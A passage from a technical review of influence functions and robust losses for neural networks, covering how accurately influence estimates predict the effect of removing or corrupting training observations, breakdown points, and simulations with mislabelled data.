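| Network and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
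|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, Concrete | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Perceptron, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 7.434 | 5.393 | 3.748 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The outputs have different scales, so figures are comparable only within a row. The five distances don't add up to the total disagreement, because changes in opposite directions can cancel. In every row, the warm-start and non-convergence gaps are far larger than the linearisation and solver errors. For logistic regression with a weight penalty, all five figures round to zero.

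Further tests on a perceptron trained on MNIST agreed with the examples above. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced all five components. Wider networks had a smaller linearisation error. Depth was not strongly related to any component, contrary to Basu and colleagues' findings.

Stronger damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. Koh and Liang had found their stochastic method more accurate than conjugate gradients because, as Bae and colleagues report, the software used different damping strengths for the two methods.

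### The proximal Bregman response function

After the first three steps, the problem is to find the weights θ that minimise

(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(μ(xᵢ, θ), μ(xᵢ, θˢ)) − ε ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

Here θˢ denotes the weights at which training stopped, and ε = 1/n corresponds to removing z. The minimising θ, as a function of ε, is the proximal Bregman response function. The first term contains the Bregman divergence

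Dᵢ(y, yˢ) = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(yˢ) − ℓᵢ′(yˢ)(y − yˢ),

where ℓᵢ(y) is the loss of observation i when the network predicts y. It measures how far the loss at y lies above its tangent at yˢ. For half the squared error, it equals ½(y − yˢ)². The recorded responses cancel, and what remains is a penalty on any change in the network's own predictions.

The response function describes how the network would change if we made it fit z less well while holding it close to its current predictions and weights. For a convex loss, the divergence is never negative and is zero at θˢ, so θˢ is the minimum at ε = 0 no matter where training stopped. The influence estimate that uses damping and the Gauss–Newton matrix is the linear approximation to this response.

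To test the match, Bae and colleagues computed the change in test loss in several ways for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. The table gives each result's Pearson correlation with the influence estimates.

| Network | Retraining from the original start | Continued training | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
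| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

If each correlation is computed from 20 removals, values between about −0.44 and 0.44 are compatible with no relationship, so the differences between the two kinds of retraining mean little. The correlations in the last column are well outside that range. The rank correlations in that column are lower for some networks, for example 0.52 for LeNet.

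Another, simpler correction is to continue training twice, once with the full data and once without the observation, and take the difference, which removes the effect of the extra training. In the example that stopped at θ = 0.9, this gives exactly the −0.0025 caused by the data. The correction raised the correlation with the influence estimates from 0.44 to 0.92 on Energy, a regression data set, and from 0.05 to 0.69 on FashionMNIST.

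### Does this response answer the question about a corrupted observation?

If the network was trained on clean data, we can reverse the sign of ε and add a corrupted observation. The response then describes how this particular network would change if we gave that observation a little weight while keeping the network close to what it has already learned. As λ goes to zero, the derivative of the response approaches the influence formula with the Gauss–Newton matrix in place of H, if that matrix is invertible. If training has converged, this formula is the ordinary influence function for a model that is linear in its weights, but the two can differ in a network with large residuals.

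The response is less useful for estimating what the network would have predicted if it had never been trained on a corrupted observation, because the objective penalizes changes to predictions that already reflect the corruption. In the two-observation example, the network already fits B's wrong response of 3. Removing B exactly cancels its term in the divergence, and the remaining terms are smallest at the existing weights, (1, 2). The prediction at (0, 1) therefore stays at 2, whereas training from scratch without B gives 0.

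Bae and colleagues call the first three differences gaps rather than errors because the quantities being compared answer different questions. This is reasonable for finding mislabelled examples, where a useful ranking is enough. When they corrupted some MNIST labels, both influence estimates and the proximal Bregman response helped to find them. But anyone who wants to know how much retraining would change the network has to count the gaps as errors.

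The argument also requires a loss that is convex in the predictions, which redescending losses are not. For the β-loss with β = 0.5, take an observation 3 standard deviations from the fit and move its prediction one standard deviation further away. The divergence is then −0.14, so it lowers the objective instead of penalising the change. The terms for other observations may offset this, but θˢ is not guaranteed to be the minimum. The proximal Bregman response is therefore well founded for squared error and Huber's loss, but it needs further conditions for the losses that most strongly limit the influence of distant responses.

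### Following a set of solutions

Wang, Wang and Ban (2025), in *Set-Valued Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, drop the requirement that the trained weights be unique. They follow the whole set of weights with zero average gradient near a given solution. If the inputs change by Δx, the possible first-order movements v of the weights are all solutions of

H v + (∂/∂x)∇ℓ · Δx = 0,

where the second term is the change in the average gradient caused by the new inputs. H doesn't need an inverse. If it has one, there is a single v, and the result is the usual influence function.

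Their small example is the network μ = θ₁θ₂x from earlier, with inputs 1 and 2 and responses 2 and 4. Every pair of weights with θ₁θ₂ = 2 fits perfectly. Reducing the inputs to 0.8 and 1.6 raises the correct product to 2.5. From the weights (1, 2), the equation allows any movement (v₁, v₂) with 2v₁ + v₂ = 0.4. The shortest, (0.16, 0.08), gives a product of about 2.41 and lowers the total loss from 0.4 to 0.012. To first order, all these movements have the same effect on the predictions, so the method and the pseudo-inverse agree on how the predictions change.

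Wang and colleagues also prove a stability result for fully connected ReLU networks. Near a given solution, the set of solutions moves by at most a constant times the change in the inputs. The proof requires the curvature matrix, combined with the derivatives of the gradient with respect to the changed input, to have full rank. With squared error and a perfect fit, the columns of both matrices lie in the span of the training gradients, so the condition fails whenever there are more weights than observations. It also fails in their small example, where the gradients are parallel. They acknowledge that some networks violate their assumptions and argue that the estimates can still be accurate.

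Their larger test used ResNet-56, an image classifier, and 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. After a change to one image, the estimated weights reduced the loss on that image from 0.0041 to 0.000019. This confirms that the estimate reaches weights with a low loss, but they didn't retrain the network to see whether training would end at those weights.

The method does not require a unique solution or an invertible curvature matrix. It still requires a zero gradient and applies only in a small neighbourhood, so in the two-minimum example it would follow the minimum near 1 and would not capture the jump to −1. It also treats maxima as solutions, because their gradients are zero too. The theory covers changes to inputs with labels held fixed, so a wrong label would need a corresponding derivation.

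### Convergence without unique weights

Majumdar and colleagues also work with a set of weights, but they study what happens as the sample grows. For the two-class log-likelihood, they prove that the distance between the fitted weights and the set of weights that give the true probabilities goes to zero. The weights may keep changing within that set while the predictions converge. The result requires independent observations, a bounded and closed set of permitted weights, and a loss that is continuous in the weights and doesn't grow too fast. They verify the conditions on the loss for fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers.

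The theorem does not require unique weights, but it assumes that training finds a global minimum of the sample loss. Majumdar and colleagues prove only that the limit points of their training algorithm have zero gradient. In the two-minimum example, the gradient is zero at both minima and at the maximum between them.

Convergence may also require a very large sample if two minima have nearly the same loss. Suppose the population value of a is −0.01 and its estimate from n observations has a standard deviation of 1/√n. With 10,000 observations, the estimate has the wrong sign, and so puts the global minimum on the wrong side, about 16 per cent of the time. With a million observations, this practically never happens.

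The theorem keeps the data distribution fixed and lets the sample grow, so it doesn't give an influence function, which requires changing the share of contamination. If one per cent of the data stays corrupted, more data brings the network closer to the best fit for the corrupted distribution.

### Linearised networks

Sun and Valaee avoid multiple minima by replacing the network with its linear approximation. The first part of the two-minimum loss, (θ² − 1)², is the squared error of a network with output θ² and a target of 1. Around θ = 1, the linear approximation to θ² is 2θ − 1, and the loss becomes 4(θ − 1)². Its curvature there is still 8, but the minimum at −1 is gone. The approximation is useful if θ stays near 1 during training, but misleading if a change in the data can move θ to −1.

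The penalty on the distance from the reference weights makes the solution unique even when the loss has flat directions. Sun and Valaee's reformulation in terms of observations instead of weights also has a unique solution if the gradients of all training outputs are linearly independent. The method still requires training to have converged and to stay where the linear approximation is accurate.

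It also still requires a convex loss, which excludes the β-loss unless the penalty is strong enough to compensate. For noise with a standard deviation of 1, the second derivative of the β-loss never falls below −0.446, whatever the value of β. A penalty λ greater than 0.446 times the largest eigenvalue of A/n therefore makes the penalised problem strongly convex. But this penalty is very strong. Under squared error, the weights would move at most about 69 per cent of the way from the reference weights to the best fit, even in the direction that the data determine most firmly.

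### Holding the trained weights fixed

Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, study how far influence estimates can shift when the training data change. For convex models with a positive definite curvature matrix, they derive an interval that contains the influence for every data distribution within a chosen distance of the training data. They argue that this approach fails for networks because a small change in the data can send training to a different minimum, which can't be predicted from the gradients at the original weights.

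For networks they therefore keep the trained weights fixed and study the scores of TRAK, an attribution method based on gradients at those weights. In their notation, the score is

φ(x)ᵀQ⁻¹φ(xᵢ), with Q = (1/n) Σ φ(xⱼ)φ(xⱼ)ᵀ + λI,

where φ is the gradient of the network's output. Apart from the damping and a factor of n, this is the leverage factor from earlier. It contains no residual factor, so it can't distinguish squared error from a robust loss at the same weights.

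On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues could guarantee the order of 68.7 per cent of the pairs of scores they compared when they measured changes in the data relative to the spread of the gradients, and none when they used ordinary Euclidean distance. The two percentages are hard to compare because the same radius allows different changes in the data under each measure. The experiment trained only the last layer of a ResNet-18, with 5,130 weights, which makes the training problem convex, so it didn't test whether training would move to another minimum.

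In the same experiment, Li and colleagues searched for wrong labels. They corrupted 10 per cent of the labels and ranked the images by each image's score with itself. The top 20 per cent of images contained 94.1 per cent of the corrupted labels. A score that depended only on the image couldn't detect labels corrupted at random, so the gradients in this test must have included information about the recorded label.

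This approach keeps the weights fixed, so it doesn't need them to vary smoothly with the data. Its guarantees therefore apply to scores at one set of weights and not to the predictions of a retrained network.

### Differentiating through the training run

Another approach treats the trained weights as the output of a sequence of updates. For gradient descent with step size η, let δₜ be the derivative of the weights at step t with respect to a small extra weight on observation z. It starts at zero and follows

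δₜ₊₁ = δₜ − η(Hₜδₜ + ∇ℓ(z, θₜ)),

where Hₜ is the curvature matrix at step t. This calculation, known as unrolling, needs neither a minimum nor an invertible curvature matrix. SOURCE and MAGIC are two methods of this kind for large networks. SOURCE divides training into segments and approximates the gradients and curvature within each, while MAGIC computes the derivative of a fixed training run exactly.

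Unrolling takes the length of training into account. If the curvature in some direction is a constant c and the gradient at z is also constant, T steps produce a share 1 − (1 − ηc)ᵀ of the movement that the influence formula predicts. For c = 0.0001, η = 0.1 and 5,000 steps, this share is 4.9 per cent. Damping with λ = 1/(ηT) = 0.002 gives 4.8 per cent, which is consistent with earlier work, cited by Bae and colleagues, that compares early stopping to a penalty on the weights. The agreement is looser at higher curvature. For c = 0.01, unrolling gives 99 per cent and damping gives 83 per cent. In a completely flat direction the influence formula is undefined, but unrolling gives a movement of −ηT∇ℓ, which grows with the number of steps.

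The method still assumes that a small change in the data has a small effect on the whole path. Suppose training on the two-minimum loss starts at θ = 0.001 with a = −0.01. The weight ends near 1, and the unrolled derivative with respect to a settles at −1/8, the same as in the influence formula. But if a is 0.01, the same start leads to a weight near −1. In the first run, the derivative is about −27 as the weight passes θ = 0.5, more than 200 times its final size, because the negative curvature near the start amplifies small differences. The positive curvature near θ = 1 then shrinks the derivative, so its final value gives no sign that a small change in a could lead to the other minimum.

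## How far do the results carry over from an infinitesimal corruption to a whole observation?

In linear regression with squared error, we can calculate the effect of removing an observation exactly and compare it with the influence estimate. Suppose an observation has residual r and leverage h on its own prediction, both from the fit that includes it. Removing it changes that prediction by hr/(1 − h), whereas the influence formula gives hr.

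To see why, let d be the difference between the recorded response and the prediction from a fit to the other observations. If the response equaled that prediction, including the observation wouldn't change the fit. Moving the response away by d then moves the prediction by hd, because least-squares predictions are linear in the responses. The remaining residual is r = (1 − h)d, so removing the observation moves the prediction back by hd = hr/(1 − h). Predictions at other inputs need the same correction factor, 1/(1 − h).

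The table shows the results for a response that lies 10 away from what the other observations predict.

| Leverage h | Residual r | Influence estimate hr | Actual change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.5 | 0.475 | 0.5 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.099 | 9.9 | 100 |

With 1,000 observations that determine 50 directions, the average leverage is 0.05 and the typical error is about 5 per cent. If they determine 900 directions, the average leverage rises to 0.9 and the typical error is a factor of ten.

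The formula overestimates the effect of adding an observation, whereas it underestimates the effect of removing one. In the earlier example of a line through the origin, removing the corrupted observation lowers the slope by 2.14, but the formula gives 0.77. Adding it back to the two correct observations raises the slope by the same 2.14, but the formula gives 6. Both estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.8.

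For other losses, the size of the error depends on how much curvature the observation contributes. Fitting a single number to nine responses of 0 and one of 100 gives 10 under squared error. Removing the outlier lowers the fit by 10, but the estimated change is 9. Under Huber's loss with c = 1.345, the fit is 0.149, and removing the outlier lowers it by 0.149, which matches the estimate exactly. The two match because a response beyond Huber's cutoff has a constant gradient and adds no curvature. The estimate stays exact as long as the other residuals remain within the cutoff.

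### When the network has memorised the corrupted response

A network that has memorised a corrupted response has a residual near 0 and a leverage h near 1 at that observation. The influence estimate is h(1 − h)d, while the actual effect of removing the observation is hd. As h approaches 1, the estimate approaches 0 and the actual effect approaches d.

The estimate is largest at h = 0.5 and is the same for h and 1 − h. Observations with leverages of 0.01 and 0.99 therefore receive the same estimate, 0.0099d, although removing them changes their predictions by 0.01d and 0.99d respectively. Someone ranking these estimates to find harmful observations would put both near the bottom.

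At h = 1 the correction becomes 0/0, but the effect of retraining can still have a definite value. Suppose the network starts with predictions of zero, stays close to its linear approximation and fits every response exactly. With K again standing for the table of inner products between training gradients, the prediction at observation i changes on its removal by

[K⁻¹y]ᵢ / [K⁻¹]ᵢᵢ.

This is the limit of r/(1 − h) as a penalty on the weights shrinks to zero. In the earlier example with two observations, the formula gives 2 for the observation with the wrong response, and retraining from zero without that observation lowers the prediction there by 2, from 3 to 1. The formula doesn't apply to training that continues from the memorised weights.

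Duplicates are a separate problem. If the training set contains two copies of a corrupted observation and the network fits both exactly, each has a residual of 0 and a leverage of ½. Removing one copy changes nothing, because the network still fits the other exactly. The influence estimate of zero is correct for removing one copy but doesn't measure the effect of removing both.

### As many weights as observations

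Cui (2026), in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation*, studied the effect of removing one observation when the number of weights d is comparable to the number of observations n. In this case, the classical convergence to the influence function fails, and an observation's influence depends on all the other training observations as well as on the observation itself and the population. When n is much larger than d, it depends only on the observation and the population.

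Cui's starting point is an approximation from earlier work on high-dimensional regression. In the notation used here, removing observation i changes the weights by approximately

(1/n) · H₍ᵢ₎⁻¹ ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ̂),

where the gradient comes from the full fit but the curvature matrix H₍ᵢ₎ comes from the data without observation i. The ordinary influence estimate uses the full curvature matrix instead. For squared error, replacing one matrix with the other produces exactly the factor 1/(1 − h). If there are twice as many observations as weights and the penalty is negligible, the average leverage is ½, so removing a typical observation has about twice the estimated effect.

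The main result is that, as n and d grow in a fixed ratio, the distribution of squared changes in the weights across a training set approaches a definite limit. For squared error, the limit is the distribution of a squared normal variable times a constant proportional to the model's test error. In a simulated classification task with 4,000 inputs and 8,000 observations, the observed distribution agreed well with the theory. Most observations had a small or moderate effect, and a few had a large one.

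On average, the influential observations in that task lay close to the decision boundary, but all the labels were correct. Under logistic loss, a correct label at a log-odds of 3 has a gradient of only 0.05, while a wrong label there has a gradient of 0.95. A mislabelled observation far from the boundary can therefore matter more than a correctly labelled one near it.

Cui's proof requires a linear model, a convex and smooth loss, a penalty on the weights and normally distributed inputs. These conditions exclude the β-loss, which isn't convex, and absolute error, which isn't smooth. Squared error also falls formally outside them, although Cui expects the result to extend to it. The version for noisy labels is a conjecture. The experiments on handwritten digits and chest X-rays use features from a ReLU network pretrained on other data, and only a linear model on top of those features is refitted.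 They therefore don't test what happens when removing an observation can change the features.

### When does a prediction break down?

Because a network's weights aren't unique, Ghosh and Jana define the breakdown point in terms of its predictions. They contaminate the response distribution at every training input with the same share ε and move the contamination further and further away. The fit breaks down if the largest prediction at the training inputs, or the estimated noise level σ, grows without bound. The asymptotic breakdown point is the largest ε, up to one half, for which this can't happen as the number of observations grows.

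A fit that hasn't broken down can still be quite wrong. If 49 per cent of normally distributed data move far to the right, the median stays finite but ends up about 2.06 standard deviations too high.

Ghosh and Jana's theorem gives a breakdown point of one half for the β-loss with 0 < β ≤ 1, and of zero for β = 0. It applies to the global minimiser of the population loss. It assumes that the noise is log-concave, that the network can represent the true function and that the contamination eventually leaves every bounded interval. For β > 0, the contamination must also have a density, which excludes a single repeated wrong value.

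The proof compares the loss at the true parameters with the loss at a fit that has escaped to infinity. Let σ₀ be the true noise level and σ₁ the noise level of the escaping fit, which may be infinite. Breakdown is impossible if

(σ₀/σ₁)^β > 1 − (1 − ε)(1 + 1/β).

The left side is never negative. For β = 1, the right side is 2ε − 1, which is negative when ε is below one half, and smaller values of β make it lower.

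This comparison assumes that the escaping fit matches neither the clean responses nor the contaminated ones. But a fit can match the contaminated responses, and then the stated conditions aren't enough. Suppose 40 per cent of the responses at every input are too high by the same huge amount, with a spread of only a twentieth of the normal noise. The network can match them by raising its output bias and shrinking σ. With β = 0.5, the loss is about −1.00 for this fit and about −0.67 for the best fit to the clean responses, in the same units. The global minimiser fits the contaminated minority because fitting a narrow cluster lowers the β-loss. If the contamination is normal and at least as spread out as the noise, the global minimiser fits the clean responses for every ε below one half.

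For β = 0 with normal noise, the breakdown point is zero. Squared error fits the mean response, so if a share ε of the responses are too high by m, the prediction rises by εm, which grows without limit as m grows.

### Absolute error has bounded influence but can break down

Minimizing absolute error is maximum likelihood estimation under Laplace noise. Although a corrupted response has bounded influence on the predictions, the method has a breakdown point of zero by Ghosh and Jana's theorem. This is because the estimated noise level grows without limit if any fixed share of the responses does. The predictions stay finite if the share of corrupted responses is the same at every input and below one half.

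Real corruption isn't spread so evenly. One wrong observation corrupts one input completely and leaves the others alone, and if that input has high leverage, the predictions can also break down. Take a line through the origin with a true slope of 2, and suppose 99 observations have input 1 and one has input 100. If we ignore the noise in the correct responses and the last response is y, the total absolute error at slope θ is

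99 · |2 − θ| + |y − 100θ|.

The second term changes faster with θ than the first, so the minimum is always at θ = y/100. If someone records y as 2,000 instead of 200, the slope rises from 2 to 20. For normal noise with standard deviation 1, the influence function gives a shift of at most about 0.012 in the prediction at input 1, even when the response at input 100 is certain to be wrong. The actual shift is 18. This bound is correct for a very small probability of corruption, but it gives no useful limit here, where one whole observation out of 100 is corrupted.

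Ghosh and Jana cite a more general result by Werner, who showed that training regression networks with a convex loss, including absolute error, has a breakdown point of zero when the data contain leverage points. Ghosh and Jana's own theorem doesn't contradict this, because the β-loss isn't convex and the theorem keeps the inputs fixed. In the example, any one observation adds at most 2 to the total β-loss with β = 0.5. Fitting the wrong response would add about 2 for each of the other 99 observations, so the global minimum stays near a slope of 2. Training can still stop at the local minimum near a slope of 20.

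### Simulations with 10 to 30 per cent corruption

Ghosh and Jana compared eight kinds of loss on seven functions. The losses were squared error, absolute error, trimmed versions of both, the log-square, Huber and Tukey losses, and the β-loss with five values of β. They simulated 1,000 data sets per function, each with 100 to 800 observations, and corrupted 0, 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the observations. They measured the squared error of the predictions on clean test data.

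The table gives results for three functions. For the oscillating function, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the corrupted responses are too high by 2 on average. For the function with three bumps, the corruption affects both the inputs and the responses. The last function has seven inputs and a noise variance of 1.

| Loss | Oscillating, 10% | Oscillating, 30% | Three bumps, 10% | Three bumps, 30% | Seven inputs, 10% | Seven inputs, 30% |
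|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.070 | 0.410 | 0.056 | 0.230 | 8.3 | 23.3 |
| Absolute error | 0.015 | 0.026 | 0.065 | 0.220 | 4.4 | 14.4 |
| Huber | 0.015 | 0.067 | 0.048 | 0.224 | 5.3 | 16.6 |
| Log-square | 0.021 | 0.106 | 0.048 | 0.164 | 6.2 | 15.2 |
| Tukey | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.013 | 10.9 | 7.2 |
| β-loss, β = 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.315 | 0.005 | 0.091 | 3.1 | 19.2 |
| β-loss, β = 0.3 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
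| β-loss, β = 1 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.019 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

Absolute error does well when only responses are wrong. When inputs are wrong too, it does about as badly as squared error, which fits the result that Ghosh and Jana cite from Werner. Tukey's loss and the β-loss with β = 0.3 keep the error low in both cases.

The best β-loss had the lowest test error, or tied for it, in 24 of the 28 combinations of function and contamination level. In the other four, squared error was slightly better for two functions on clean data, absolute error was better for the function with seven inputs, also on clean data (2.12 against 2.16), and Tukey's loss was better for the oscillating function at 10 per cent contamination (0.0130 against 0.0132). Differences this small may be noise, since the tables report averages without standard errors. The comparison also favours the β-loss, because it uses the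 best of five settings for each combination. With β fixed at 0.3, for example, the error for |x|^(2/3) at 30 per cent contamination was 0.022, compared with 0.017 for absolute error and 0.014 for Tukey's loss.

For squared error, the influence function still approximates the effect of corruption well at these high levels. For the oscillating function, it predicts that corrupting a share ε of the responses raises the predictions by 2ε. At 30 per cent corruption, the rise is 0.6, which adds 0.36 to the squared error of 0.013 on clean data, for a predicted total of about 0.37. The measured total was 0.41.

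For the β-loss with β = 0.1, the influence function is accurate at 10 per cent contamination but fails at 20 per cent, where it implies that the predictions rise by only 0.02 standard deviations of the noise. We can see what the global minimiser does by calculating the population loss for a constant function with the same noise and contamination. At 10 per cent, the loss is lowest close to the clean fit. At 20 per cent, it is lowest when σ is about eight times too large and the predictions are about 3 standard deviations too high. This would give a test error of about 0.10, and the simulations gave 0.116 for the oscillating function and 0.099 for |x|^(2/3).

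The theoretical breakdown point of one half for β = 0.1 doesn't rule this out, because it concerns contamination that moves infinitely far away. Here the corrupted responses lie about 20 standard deviations from the fit, close enough for a wide noise distribution to cover them.

The network for the function with seven inputs had 2,011 weights and only 200 observations. Trained with squared error on clean data, it had a training error of 0.023, far below the noise variance of 1, so it had memorised most of the noise. The residuals were therefore small, and influence estimates based on them would be too. Yet corrupting 30 per cent of the responses raised the test error from 2.8 to 23.3. With Tukey's loss, the test error was already 13.7 on clean data.

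None of these runs corrupts only one observation. Even in the smallest data sets, 10 per cent contamination means ten wrong responses, and for most of the functions the errors tend to push the fit in the same direction. The simulations test whether a loss withstands many errors at once, which is harder than withstanding one error of the same size. We can't infer the effect of one error from them, because the effects of individual observations need not sum to the combined effect, as the sudden failure at β = 0.1 shows.

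### Wrong labels in image data

Jana and Ghosh ran similar experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They changed 10 to 50 per cent of the training labels to a randomly chosen wrong class and measured accuracy on images with correct labels. The table gives some of the accuracies, in per cent. Trimmed cross-entropy ignores a fixed share of the examples, here 20 per cent.

| Loss | MNIST, 10% | MNIST, 50% | Fashion, 10% | Fashion, 50% | CIFAR-10, 10% | CIFAR-10, 50% |
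|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 97.5 | 95.9 | 79.1 | 71.8 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Trimmed cross-entropy | 95.0 | 62.0 | 87.7 | 63.3 | 65.1 | 38.2 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 97.6 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 83.4 | 55.3 | 40.7 |
| β-loss, β = 0.5 | 94.4 | 56.0 | 85.4 | 63.8 | 60.8 | 30.5 |
| S-divergence, β = 0.05, λ = −0.8 | 97.6 | 94.5 | 86.1 | 84.4 | 63.2 | 44.8 |

The S-divergence losses did well on all three data sets, but they weren't always best. Absolute error had the highest accuracy on MNIST at 40 and 50 per cent noise, and trimmed cross-entropy had the highest on CIFAR-10 at 10 per cent, though both did much worse elsewhere. With β = 0 and λ = −0.8, the S-divergence loss reached only 19 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with clean labels.

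The β-loss with β = 0.5 lost far more accuracy at high noise than the S-divergence loss with λ = −0.8. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the β-loss recovers the label probabilities in the data, while an S-divergence with negative λ exaggerates the probability of the most likely class. Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest predicted probability, so that exaggeration doesn't lower the measured accuracy.

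In a large enough population, even 50 per cent random noise wouldn't stop cross-entropy or the β-loss from choosing the right class. Half of the labels for a clear image of a cat would still be "cat", and each of the nine wrong classes would have less than 6 per cent. The loss of accuracy must therefore come largely from finite data, where a flexible network can memorise individual wrong labels, an effect that the population influence function leaves out. If all the errors went to one wrong class instead, that class would overtake the correct one at 50 per cent.

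A rough calculation gives the average effect of a single wrong label. On Fashion-MNIST, 10 per cent noise, or about 6,000 wrong labels, lowered the accuracy of a model trained with cross-entropy from 88.9 to 80.2 per cent on 10,000 test images. If the effects added up, each wrong label would cause about 0.15 additional test errors. Some labels could have a much larger effect than this average, and finding them would require changing labels one at a time.
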